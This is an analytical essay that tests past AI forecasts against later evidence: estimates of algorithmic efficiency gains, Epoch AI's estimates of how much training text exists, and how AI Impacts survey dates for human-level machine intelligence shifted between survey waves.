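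### The tournament's question about ImageNet

In Question 48 of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters estimated how far training efficiency on ImageNet would have improved over AlexNet by the end of 2024 and 2030. Hadshar derived halving times from their answers. The superforecasters' medians imply 1.6 years, and the low and high ends of their 90% ranges imply 3.4 and 1.5 years. The superforecasters had been more conservative than Cotra on spending and computing prices, but they expected faster algorithmic progress than she did. Much of the difference is probably because Cotra allowed for the gap between ImageNet and transformative AI, which the tournament question gave forecasters no reason to do. Applying Hadshar's factor of 1.7 to the superforecasters' median halving time gives 2.7 years, well within Cotra's range.

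Even for ImageNet, the superforecasters expected a slowdown. Their answers imply growth of 1.2x to 1.6x a year, below the 1.7x trend up to 2019. The experts' range, 1.4x to 1.7x, just reaches the trend. Some forecasters did extrapolate the full trend. One set of calculations, quoted by Hadshar, multiplied the existing 44-fold gain by 8.7 for the four years "from 2020 to 2024" and arrived at 382-fold. But the last data point was from May 2019, so the same trend would have reached about 900-fold by the end of 2024.

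Forecasters who expected less progress argued that rapid growth usually falls back toward the average, that past gains had come in jumps with long gaps between them, and that any good classifier might need some minimum amount of computation. They also argued that the field had become more interested in very large models than in efficient ones. One team noticed that nobody had submitted a new result to the page OpenAI had set up for the purpose. These were good reasons to expect slow progress on question 48, because by 2022 few researchers had any use for a more efficient AlexNet, but they had little bearing on language models, where companies were about to spend heavily and every saving was valuable.

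Epoch AI's Direct Approach model used a default 80% range of 0.21 to 0.65 orders of magnitude a year (1.6x to 4.5x) for progress in language and vision algorithms. This default range starts almost exactly where the superforecasters' range ends. Hadshar also gives a second, higher version of the Direct Approach range.

### Which estimates fall outside which ranges

| Estimate | What it covers | Halving time in months | Growth per year | Gain over five years |
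|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | AlexNet-level image classification | 16 (no interval) | 1.7x | 13x |
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | 24 to 42, by hypothesis | 1.2x to 1.4x | 2.7x to 5.7x |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | AlexNet-level image classification, 2024 to 2030 | 19 (18 to 41) | 1.5x | 9x |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Image classification | 9 (4 to 25) | 2.5x | 100x |
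| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models | 8 (5 to 14) | 2.8x | 180x |
| Epoch AI's current figure | Language models | 7.6 | 3x | 243x |

Cotra's input can't strictly be called a miss, because she didn't say how likely the true value was to fall within her range of 24 to 42 months. All three later central estimates are far outside that range. The interval for image classification extends to 25.4 months, so it just includes her fastest value, 24 months, and excludes the slower ones. The interval for language models excludes every value she used, as well as the 16 months she started from, which is well inside the interval for image classification.

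The later studies agree with one another much better. The interval for language models fits entirely inside the 2022 interval for image classification, and Epoch AI's threefold gain is inside both. Later estimates have so far stayed within the 2022 interval, but a forecast that used it as an input would have been very uncertain.

### Gains that grow with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) poses the most important challenge to these figures. It reports experiments with language models at different scales, using as a baseline the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time. Together, all the innovations in the experiments reduced the computation needed to match a Transformer trained with only 10^15 operations by a factor of about 7.9. At 10^16 operations, the total gain could be as low as 20-fold, which is less than the gain from hardware. Training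 GPT-3 took about 30 million times as many operations as this larger figure.

A halving every eight months from 2012 to 2023 compounds to more than 90,000-fold, and even a halving every 14 months gives about 700-fold. If the 20-fold gain is spread over the same eleven years, the halving time is about 31 months, which is outside the intervals of both earlier studies and in the middle of Cotra's range.

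The explanation is that a better algorithm can save a larger share of the computation in a larger model. Suppose the old design's error is proportional to *C*^(−*a*), where *C* is the computation, and the new design's error is proportional to *C*^(−*b*), with *b* larger than *a*. To match the new design at computation *C*, the old one needs an amount proportional to *C*^(*b*/*a*). The saving, measured as the ratio of the two amounts, is therefore proportional to *C*^(*b*/*a* − 1), which rises with *C* even if nothing new is invented. If *b* is 25% larger than *a* (an invented figure), every tenfold increase in computation makes the saving 1.8 times larger, and five such increases make it 18 times larger.

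Forecasts that multiply spending, prices and algorithms treat the three as independent. If much of the algorithmic progress comes from running the same algorithms at larger scale, it will slow when growth in computation slows. In that case, a modeler who assumes that spending will eventually grow more slowly, as Cotra did, should also assume slower growth in algorithmic efficiency from that point on.

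Progress was also concentrated in very few steps. On a logarithmic scale, the move from LSTMs to Transformers made up 72% of the gain that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measures for models of 2023 size. Most of the rest came from a change in how developers divide computation between a larger model and more training text. If the same 72% applied to the trend that Ho and colleagues found, everything apart from the Transformer would have halved the requirement only every 29 months. A trend fitted to 2012–2023 therefore covers a period with one very large advance. Extending it means assuming that such advances will keep arriving at about that rate, or that the existing ones will yield further gains as models grow. With so few large advances in the record, the uncertainty about the next decade must be much wider than the range of 5 to 14 months estimated for the last one.

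### What the difference does to a forecast

Alexander's comparison in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses yearly multiples that John Crox assembled in 2025 to check Davidson's takeoff model.

| | Cotra | Davidson | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Algorithms | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

The three are close together on spending, and Alexander concludes that algorithmic progress was the main error. Small differences in a yearly multiple compound into very large ones. Over five years, growth of 1.3x a year gives a 3.7-fold gain, while 3x a year gives a 243-fold gain, about 65 times as much.

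The effect on dates is smaller, because the wait depends on the logarithm of the growth rate. Suppose the requirement is a million times the present level of effective compute. Cotra has spending growing 1.4x a year and prices halving every 2.5 years, which gives 1.32x more compute per dollar each year, so physical compute grows 1.85x a year. If algorithms improve 1.3x a year, effective compute grows 2.4x a year and the wait is 15.8 years. If algorithms improve 3x a year, effective compute grows 5.5x a year and the wait is 8.1 years.

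Alexander gives the forecast total as 3.6x a year, against an actual 10.7x. The 3.6 seems to be a slip, since it is also the figure he cites from Epoch AI for the growth of physical compute, and Cotra's factors multiply to about 2.4. If the forecast had been 3.6x, the algorithmic input would account for more than three quarters of the shortfall, measured in logarithms. With 2.4x it accounts for 56%, and the rest comes from physical compute, including growth in the length of training runs, which neither Cotra nor Davidson had modeled.

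His conclusion holds up better for past years. The 1.4x for spending matches what Cotra assumed for 2025 to 2040, but she expected spending to grow 2.2x to 2.7x a year before then. With those rates, her forecast of physical compute is fairly close to Epoch AI's 3.6x, and algorithms account for about 80% or more of the shortfall.

### Was AlexNet too easy a test?

Alexander attributes the error to measuring progress on an easy task, matching AlexNet. He argues that easy tasks show slow progress because researchers have already found the simple improvements. He adds that later research found the measured speed of progress to vary tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

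Erdil and Besiroglu, who did that research, give a somewhat different reason. An old design can reach an easy score with more computation, so the saving from a new design looks modest. But the old design might never reach a hard score, however much computation it gets, and the saving then looks almost unlimited. They calculated halving times for five levels of accuracy on ImageNet, including 7.7 months at 60% (slightly below AlexNet's level), 6.7 months at 80%, 5.4 months at 84% and 0.67 months at 88%.

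Nearly all of the tenfold variation comes from the last step, close to the best scores of the time. Between 60% and 84%, the halving time changes by a factor of only 1.4. At roughly AlexNet's level it is 7.7 months, less than half of the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found there. They also checked a harder target, the score of the 2015 network ResNet-50, and got 17 months. So an easy target can't be the main reason their halving time was so much longer.

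The choice of data probably matters more. Hernandez and Brown retrained old networks with modern code and noted that their AlexNet started from better initial settings than the original. Their baseline therefore already included some of the progress since 2012, so the comparison didn't count it. Erdil and Besiroglu used results as first published, which keeps that progress in. They also mention faster software libraries, but these should make little difference to a count of operations.

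Estimates of algorithmic progress based on published results can include gains that didn't come from algorithms, because the year term in the fitted equation captures every improvement over time except changes in the amounts of computation and data. If developers learned to select better training examples, a model would reach a given score with less computation, and the gain would be counted as algorithmic progress. This may not matter at first for a forecast of what AI systems can do, because the saving is real either way. It matters later if good data becomes scarce while algorithms keep improving.

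Cotra's argument that progress toward transformative AI would be slower than progress on narrow benchmarks remains untested. Predicting the next word in Wikitext is also a narrow benchmark. The studies since 2020 show that she started from too slow a rate for the benchmarks, but not how fast the compute needed for transformative AI has been falling, since nobody knows what it was in 2020 or what it is now.

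Measuring algorithmic progress directly at the scale of the largest models is too expensive. To confirm a 243-fold gain over five years, a company would have to train a five-year-old design with 243 times the computation of a current model. For a model like Grok 4, whose training cost an estimated $490 million, that would cost about $120 billion.

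## Did the supply of training text turn out larger than its stated range?

Developers need more text to make good use of more compute. In 2022, researchers at Epoch AI estimated how much suitable text existed and gave a 90% range. Their 2024 estimate was about 27 times higher than the first and 14 times the top of the old range. Nobody can count the text directly, so the new figure is also an estimate, but developers have since reported training sets larger than the top of the old range.

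### Counting the text

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) separately estimated the stock of text of any quality, which they called the low-quality stock, and the stock of high-quality text, which developers preferred. They defined text as high-quality if it had passed some test of usefulness, such as peer review for a scientific paper, years of editing for a Wikipedia article, or perhaps readers' upvotes for a web page.

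They built five models of the stock of low-quality text. One multiplied the world's population by the share of people online and by 10,000 to 100,000 words per user per year, then added up the years. Another started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The models' median estimates ranged from 96 trillion words for Common Crawl to 146,000 trillion for all digitally recorded speech. The combined estimate was 740 trillion words, with a 90% interval from 69 trillion to 71,000 trillion. The top of that interval came from the two models they trusted least. They thought a single rich company could very likely get about 100 trillion words.

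The high-quality estimate was much narrower, at 9 trillion words with an interval of 4.6 to 17 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues counted three kinds of text: digitized books (0.6 to 1.8 trillion words), scientific papers (0.6 to 1 trillion) and public code (0.3 to 4.2 trillion). Based on three existing training sets, they assumed that these would make up 30% to 50% of any high-quality collection. If the three came to 3.6 trillion words and made up 40% of the total, for example, the total would be 9 trillion. They inferred the amount of web text, the largest remaining part, from the mix of sources developers were using at the time, without counting it.

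### Projecting the demand

Villalobos and colleagues projected the size of training sets in two ways. One continued the historical trend, in which the sets doubled every 15.8 months, with an interval of 11.2 to 20.9 months. The other applied DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling law to a forecast of training compute. Under this law, the best size for a training set grows with the square root of compute, so a run with 100 times the compute needs 10 times the text.

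The largest training set in October 2022 had about 2 trillion words, and the whole stock of high-quality text was a little over four times as large. The two projections had that stock running out in mid-2024 and early 2024, with 90% intervals that together ran from early 2023 to late 2025. For low-quality text, the median dates were 2032 and 2040. The paper's headline dates were "before 2026" for high-quality text and between 2030 and 2050 for low-quality text.

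The forecasters were less certain than these intervals implied. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, a summary published that November, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) called it unrealistic to assume that current trends would continue without major gains in data efficiency. In a poll, Epoch AI staff put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at about 20%.

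### The 2024 estimate in the same units

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) replaced the two grades of text with a single "effective stock" of public text that is written by people and good enough to train on, adjusted for training on the same text more than once. Epoch AI estimates this stock at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and gives an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032 for the year in which a model will use all of it.

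The 2022 figures are in words and the 2024 figures are in tokens. A token averages about 0.8 English words, so dividing a word count by 0.8 gives the token count.

| Estimate | Trillions of words | Trillions of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality stock, 2022 | 9 (4.6 to 17) | 11 (5.8 to 21) |
| Low-quality stock, 2022 | 740 (69 to 71,000) | 930 (86 to 89,000) |
| Effective stock, 2024 | 240 (80 to 800) | 300 (100 to 1,000) |

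Even the low end of the new estimate is nearly five times the high end of the old interval for high-quality text. But the new estimate is inside the old interval for low-quality text and well below its median. The new estimate is higher than the old one for high-quality text because the researchers had concluded that developers could use far more of the internet, not because they had discovered that the internet was much larger.

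### Filtered web text

One reason for the change was an experiment by the team behind Falcon, a family of language models from Abu Dhabi. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) tested the common belief that a good model needs books, papers and other curated text alongside web pages. The team started from Common Crawl and removed fraudulent and adult sites, menus, advertisements and anything not in English, which left 48% of the documents. Simple rules against repetitive text and machine-generated spam cut this to 23%. Removing exact and near duplicates then took out about half of what was left.

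The result was 5 trillion tokens of English text. Penedo and colleagues trained models of up to 7.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on samples of it. With equal compute, these models clearly outperformed models trained on The Pile, a curated collection, and they matched GPT-3 models of similar size. The team had excluded Wikipedia and other standard curated sources, so the models achieved this performance with web pages alone.

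These models were small, and their test tasks mostly measure general language ability. But the same team was confident enough in the method to use it on a much larger scale. According to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), Falcon's full training set had 3.5 trillion tokens, 84% of them from the web.

The experiment undermined the assumption behind the 2022 estimate, because if web text can replace curated text, the supply of books and papers no longer limits how much web text a developer can use. It didn't show by itself that the estimate was too low, since five trillion tokens is less than the estimate.

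### Training on the same text again

Most developers of large language models had trained on each text only once, and some researchers advised against repetition. For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models to measure how repeating text affects performance. They cited the forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024 as a motive. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes through 44 billion tokens. Its error on new text was only 0.5% higher than when the same model was trained on 178 billion different tokens in one pass.

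They summarized the results in a formula for effective data. If *U* is the number of unique tokens and *R* is the number of passes after the first, then

effective data = *U* × [1 + *R*\* × (1 − e^(−*R*/*R*\*))]

where *R*\* is a constant that they estimated at about 15. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the unique text, and 16 passes are worth about 10.5 times. More passes add less and less, and the total can never exceed 16 times. Epoch AI used a factor of 2 to 5, which by this formula corresponds to between two and six passes, so it stayed close to the part of the curve where repetition costs little.

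Later experiments found that the formula overestimates the value of heavy repetition. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models for up to 16 passes and found that each additional pass did more damage than the one before. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also reports that error eventually rises again, whereas the formula predicts that it levels off. Muennighoff and colleagues had seen this rise in some of their own runs but left it out of the formula.

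This matters less for Epoch AI's factor than it might seem, because the damage from repeating text depends on how large the model is relative to its unique text. In one test by Lovelace and colleagues, the model they recommended had 2.2 billion parameters for 500 million unique tokens, or more than four parameters per token. A model built to the Chinchilla proportions trains on 20 tokens per parameter, so with four passes over its text it has five unique tokens per parameter. In the simplest version of their law, each pass would do about 22 times less damage at that ratio. But nobody has published such a comparison for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, and the upper end of Epoch AI's factor is less certain than the lower end.

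### A wrong count or a new definition?

Epoch AI attributes a fivefold increase to filtered web text and a further factor of 2 to 5 to repeating text during training. Multiplying the old estimate of 11 trillion tokens by both factors gives about 110 to 280 trillion. On a logarithmic scale, filtered web text accounts for about half of the increase to 300 trillion, and repetition accounts for between a fifth and a half.

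The part of the increase due to repetition reflects a changed definition. The 2022 estimate counted only unique words, while the new one also counts repeated readings of the same text. Dividing the new estimate by 2 to 5 to remove the repetition gives 60 to 150 trillion unique tokens, still about three to seven times the top of the old range.

The half of the shift due to web text is harder to classify, but it is better described as a wrong count than as a lowered standard. The training sets used as models for the 2022 estimate already contained a good deal of web text that other teams had selected with automatic filters. The researchers accepted this kind of text as high-quality, then assumed that its amount would stay in proportion to the amount of books, papers and code. Their paper estimated Common Crawl at 96 trillion words, so they could have counted web text separately. One could still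 say that Epoch AI lowered its standard, because Penedo and colleagues used automatic rules, and a page that passes them has not gone through anything like peer review. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, gave roughly this explanation in 2024, as described below.

The two estimates may also cover different languages. The 2022 summary describes the stock as English text, although some of the models behind it covered internet users worldwide, and the 2024 estimate covers all languages. About 45% of the pages in Common Crawl are in English. Applying that share to the 60 to 150 trillion unique tokens gives 27 to 68 trillion, which is still above the old range. Another estimate puts the English share at 20%, which gives 12 to 30 trillion and overlaps with the old range. The low end of the 2024 interval, divided by the largest repetition factor, also falls just inside the old range. The re-estimate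 makes it likely, but not certain, that the old range was too low.

The 2022 interval was narrow because it reflected uncertainty about quantities such as the number of digitized books and the average length of a paper. The larger uncertainty was about which text developers would be able to use. Villalobos and colleagues listed possible better ways "to extract high-quality data from low-quality sources" among their limitations, but they did not widen the interval to allow for them. Penedo and colleagues published such a method eight months later.

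### The old dates in the AI Index

In April 2024, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, a widely read annual survey of the field, reprinted the dates forecast in 2022 and warned that developers could use up high-quality text by 2024. Both findings that led Epoch AI to revise its estimate had by then been public for about ten months.

Sevilla corrected the impression within days, in an interview for *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* (Quach, 2024). He said that Epoch AI was preparing new estimates and expected public text to last another five or six years. He explained that his team was now "less sure" how important it was to train only on high-quality text.

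The next edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), gave the range as 2026 to 2032. It describes the new projections as differing "slightly" from the old ones, in a passage that Durner quotes on his blog. The dates did change only slightly, but the estimated stock changed much more. Sevilla told Quach that the amount of text used in training was growing by 200% a year, which means tripling annually. At that rate, a stock 27 times larger lasts only three years longer, which moves a median of mid-2024 to mid-2027. Epoch AI's new estimate was 2028.

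Demand also fell outside its stated range. It tripled each year, doubling every 7.6 months, compared with every 11.2 to 20.9 months in the 2022 trend. That range was a confidence interval for past growth, but the researchers used the trend to forecast. If they had corrected the stock estimate and kept the slower growth, the median date would have moved by more than six years instead of three.

### Training sets since 2022

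Training sets reached the 2022 central estimate of the stock of high-quality text, 11 trillion tokens, almost exactly when forecast. In April 2024 Meta released Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens, six times as many as the largest training set of October 2022. Developers later used even more, although the 2022 estimate implied that high-quality text had run out.

In 2025 Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models, and Meta reported about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Both figures are well above 21 trillion, the top of the old range, but neither measures exactly what Epoch AI had estimated. Qwen3's training set covers 119 languages and includes text written by earlier models, and Llama 4's includes images. Companies may also count repeated text each time, whereas Epoch AI's data on training sets counts each item once, according to Our World in Data (2026). A better comparison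 is RedPajama-Data-v2, a public collection of filtered web text that Together released in 2023. It has 30 trillion tokens, although they are in five languages. None of these figures is decisive alone, but together they make it hard to defend 21 trillion as an upper limit on usable text.

The developers of the strongest closed models seldom publish the size of their training sets, so outsiders have to infer it from compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run with Grok 4's estimated 5×10^26 operations would use about 41 trillion tokens. Many developers "overtrain", giving a smaller model more text so that it is cheaper to run. Llama 3 was trained on about ten times as much text per parameter as the Chinchilla ratio, and a run of Grok 4's size in that style would use about 130 trillion tokens. Depending on xAI's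 choices, the largest known run could have used anywhere from a seventh to more than two-fifths of the 2024 central estimate of the text supply.

### Text that people did not write

Some prominent people in AI think the supply of training text has already run out. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes Elon Musk's claim that developers have exhausted all human data and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's remark that the world has reached "peak data". Durner also mentions OpenAI researchers who said, when discussing GPT-4.5, that data now limited training more than compute did.

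These statements are compatible with a stock of 300 trillion tokens if the shortage is in the best text. Lovelace and colleagues say that raw text is abundant but good data is the bottleneck, because developers now filter the web much more aggressively and repeat the best parts. The premise of the 2022 estimate, that a small amount of text is much more valuable than the rest, was sounder than its number. An estimate of usable text that gave less weight to mediocre pages would probably fall between the two.

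Synthetic data, which AI models generate, could relieve the shortage. In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues noted that it might make the stock practically infinite, but they didn't know how useful it would be. In 2024 Epoch AI judged that it reliably improved models only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and programming. The 2024 AI Index describes experiments in which models trained mainly on other models' output produced an increasingly narrow range of text. According to The Living Library, the 2026 edition still found that synthetic data was not a full substitute in the main phase of training.

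Mathematics and programming are also the fields where reinforcement learning works best. A developer gives the model problems, a program checks its answers, and training reinforces whatever led to the correct ones. This takes a lot of compute and many problems but very little new human text. Both of Epoch AI's methods for projecting demand assume that larger training runs need more text, which is less true when much of the compute goes to reinforcement learning. If half of Grok 4's training operations had gone to reinforcement learning, the calculation above would give 29 trillion tokens instead of 41 trillion.

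More text is not always the best way to improve models that learn from written examples of reasoning. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, in a later phase of training, repeating a small set of long worked solutions improved models more than adding new ones did.

### Can anyone judge the range of 2026 to 2032 yet?

Epoch AI's 80% interval leaves about a 10% chance that a model would use the whole stock of training text before 2026, and there is no sign that one did. The largest disclosed training sets are less than half the low estimate of the stock. Epoch AI had also calculated that developers would use the whole stock by 2025 if they overtrained their models by a factor of 100, and by 2027 with a factor of 5, but it did not assign probabilities to these scenarios.

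The interval has only just begun, so it is too early to score the rest. Training on the whole stock at the Chinchilla proportions would take about 5×10^28 operations, 100 times Grok 4's total. If training compute had kept growing 5x a year after Grok 4, a developer would reach that level around the middle of 2028, the year Epoch AI had expected. But as of mid-2026, nobody had announced a larger training run than Grok 4's.

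The forecast may be hard to score even in 2032, because it assumes that training sets keep growing as they did before 2024. If developers put most of their additional compute into reinforcement learning and synthetic data, they may never train a model on 300 trillion tokens of human text. The forecast's date range would then be wrong even if its estimate of the stock of text was correct.

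## How did experts' dates for human-level AI move between surveys?

Some forecasts use a date for human-level AI from a survey of researchers, for instance to estimate how many years remain to prepare. The longest-running source of such dates is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. Its best-known figure is the year by which researchers, taken together, see a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That year moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the next survey, fourteen months later.

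### Who answered, and what they answered

For the first two surveys, AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. It got 352 responses in 2016 and 738 in 2022. In October 2023 it added four more venues, wrote to every author it could find an address for, and offered $50 for taking part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 responses, 15% of the people reached. Each person saw a random selection of the questions, and 1,714 answered the one about HLMI.

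Another 774 respondents answered a question about the full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than workers. Both groups were told to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

The questions came in two formats. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone. The other half gave the probability of reaching it within 10, 20 and 40 years, or 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL. (The mismatch began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and AI Impacts kept it so that the results would stay comparable.)

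| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers on HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| Year with a 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Answers on FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |
| Year with a 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Year with a 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

AI Impacts ran a fourth wave in 2024 and got 1,580 responses. The full title of its paper, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, ends with "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which indicates that the expected dates moved earlier, but not by how much.

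### How three answers become a curve

Each respondent's three answers are points on a curve that shows the probability of the milestone rising over time. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to these points. This distribution starts at zero, has a long right tail and takes its shape from two adjustable numbers. That is usually too few to match three points exactly, so the fitted curve only approximates the answers.

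Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalyzed the 2023 data and found that the fitted curves matched more than 15% of the answers he examined very poorly. One respondent gave a 90% chance of a milestone within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. The fitting method minimizes squared differences in probability, so the gap between 90% and 99.98% counts as small, although the odds differ by a factor of several hundred. When Adamczewski used curves that pass through all three of a respondent's points instead, the combined forecast hardly changed.

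Grace and colleagues average the respondents' probability curves year by year. If three people put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 5%, 10% and 75%, the combined forecast for 2040 is 30%, although two of the three think it very unlikely. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

Averaging probabilities gives a lot of weight to a confident minority for early dates. Among the 2023 respondents who gave a probability of HLMI within ten years, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. For later dates, skeptics hold the average down even when most respondents are nearly certain. The combined curve is therefore much more spread out than a typical respondent's own.

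Averaging the years instead would not work, because some people answered "never", which AI Impacts recorded as 100 million years. This pushes the mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI to about 457,000 years. Adamczewski prefers to take the median respondent's probability for each year, though he has very little confidence that this is better. He also pools the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight. For the 2023 survey, this gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The same survey can yield a median of 2047, 2073 or 2116, depending on which question the analyst uses and how they combine the answers.

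### Is a thirteen-year move a miss?

No machine meets the definition of HLMI, so the move from 2060 to 2047 was a change of opinion, not a missed forecast. The 2023 median of 2047 was also well within the 2022 distribution. In 2022, researchers put the chance of HLMI at 10% before 2029 and 50% before 2060, and a straight line between those two points implies about 33% before 2047.

The 2023 distribution is just as wide, reaching 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110 in Adamczewski's table. The much narrower band around the curve in published charts is a confidence interval for the average opinion. It narrowed in 2023 because more people answered, although their views were no closer together than before.

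The median alone omits the chance of earlier dates. A planner who entered 2060 as a fixed date in 2022 would have treated HLMI by 2040 as impossible, then had to move the date thirteen years earlier at the next survey. With the whole distribution, the planner would have started with a chance of about 24% by 2040 and raised it to about 37%, which is still a large revision but might not overturn the plan.

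Adamczewski advises against summarizing the survey by its median year and suggests giving the 20% and 80% years instead. He also checked how other researchers were citing the 2023 results. Of the first 20 papers he found, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, and six of those gave only the HLMI date. The FAOL date was 69 years later, though the question was very similar and was put to researchers from the same pool.

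A median date also exaggerates changes of opinion when the forecast probability rises slowly from year to year. Between 2022 and 2023, the median date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116, almost four times as far as the HLMI date. Yet the probability of reaching each milestone by its new median date rose by the same amount, from about 33% to 50%. The 33% for FAOL is an estimate from a straight line between two points in the 2022 forecast, 10% in 2050 and 50% in 2164.

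### The coherence test

Opinions should change when evidence arrives, but a forecaster should not be able to predict the direction in which her own will change. Suppose she puts the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 33% and expects to say 40% next year. If she thinks next year's reasons will be good ones, she should raise her probability now. In symbols,

probability today = expected value of the probability later

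This allows large revisions as long as the possible increases and decreases balance on average. If her probability is about 33% and she sees one chance in four of news that would raise it to 50%, then it has to fall to about 27% on average in the other three cases, because 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 27% is about 33%.

The rule applies to the probability of an event by a fixed year. It doesn't apply to median dates, which drift later whenever time passes and the event doesn't happen. To test the surveys, we need the probability that respondents in each wave gave for the same year. The table estimates these probabilities by drawing straight lines between the published points, including Adamczewski's 20% points for 2023.

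| Event | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI by 2029 | 14% | 10% | 15% |
| HLMI by 2040 | 27% | 24% | 37% |
| HLMI by 2047 | 34% | 33% | 50% |
| FAOL by 2116 | 41% | 33% | 50% |

The real curves tend to flatten as they rise, so the 2016 and 2022 figures for 2047 are probably a few points too low, and the increase in 2023 was somewhat less than 17 points.

The probabilities fell in every row between 2016 and 2022 and rose in every row in 2023. Nobody could have predicted the direction of the second change from the first. The 2024 results were "sooner" again, but two moves in the same direction are too few to show a pattern. If the dates also move earlier in each of the next few surveys, that would suggest researchers are reacting too slowly to new evidence, and readers would be justified in expecting earlier dates than the researchers give.

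The size of the changes can also be tested. If a coherent forecaster starts at probability *p*, the squared changes in her forecast until the question is settled add up to *p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is 0.22 for *p* = 0.33. If news arrived evenly over the 25 years from 2022 to 2047, fourteen months would account for about 0.010 of that total, or a typical change of 10 percentage points. The actual change of up to 17 points was large but not absurd.

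The same calculation for 2016 to 2022 gives a typical change of about 21 points, but the actual change was one point. So small a change over six years that included the release of GPT-3 is at least as odd as the jump in 2023. Researchers may have paid too little attention to earlier progress and caught up in 2023. But the calculation is only a rough guide, because news doesn't arrive evenly, good and bad news can cancel out, and an average over hundreds of people moves less than one person's forecast. The rule behind it also describes a single person, while each wave of the survey drew a new sample.

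### New evidence, new people or new wording?

The obvious explanation for the jump is what happened between the two surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, Google and Anthropic released chatbots, and two widely signed open letters warned about the risks of AI. Researchers who had thought in 2022 that such systems were many years away had good reason to move their dates earlier.

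But AI Impacts had also widened the pool from two venues to six, and survey results can depend heavily on who answers. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked US adults and Anthropic's staff whether AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. 39% of the US adults and 91% of the staff expected it. If researchers from the new venues predicted much earlier dates for human-level AI, the average would have moved even if nobody had changed their mind.

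The evidence suggests that a change in who responded does not explain the shift. Grace and colleagues found that 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML had very similar opinions to the full sample. Region made the clearest difference, since researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 11 years earlier than the rest. Even going from a sample with none of these researchers to one made up entirely of them would move the date by only about 11 years. Answers to other questions hardly changed. In all three waves, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty. If the newer samples had contained many more AI enthusiasts, those answers would probably have changed too.

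People who decline to take part could also distort the results. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, but Grace and colleagues found no significant link between citations and HLMI dates. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods adds that women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate. It also says the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, which gave people with strong views on risk little extra reason to respond. Any such bias could explain the jump only if it changed sharply between 2022 and 2023.

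The raw answers moved too, so the curve fitting did not create the shift. The tables in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first wave, give median answers of 100 years for a 50% chance of full automation of labor and 200 years for a 90% chance. In 2023 the median answers to the same questions were 70 and 100 years.

AI Impacts kept the wording of both questions the same across surveys, so wording can't explain the change between them. But answers depended heavily on which question people were asked, so any single date deserves little weight. In 2023, people who named years for given probabilities put the 50% point for HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, while people who gave probabilities for set years put it 34 years away, in 2057. These groups were random halves of the same sample, and the difference between them is larger than the 13-year move between surveys.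 The combined forecast gives the two formats equal weight, but it doesn't show which is more accurate.

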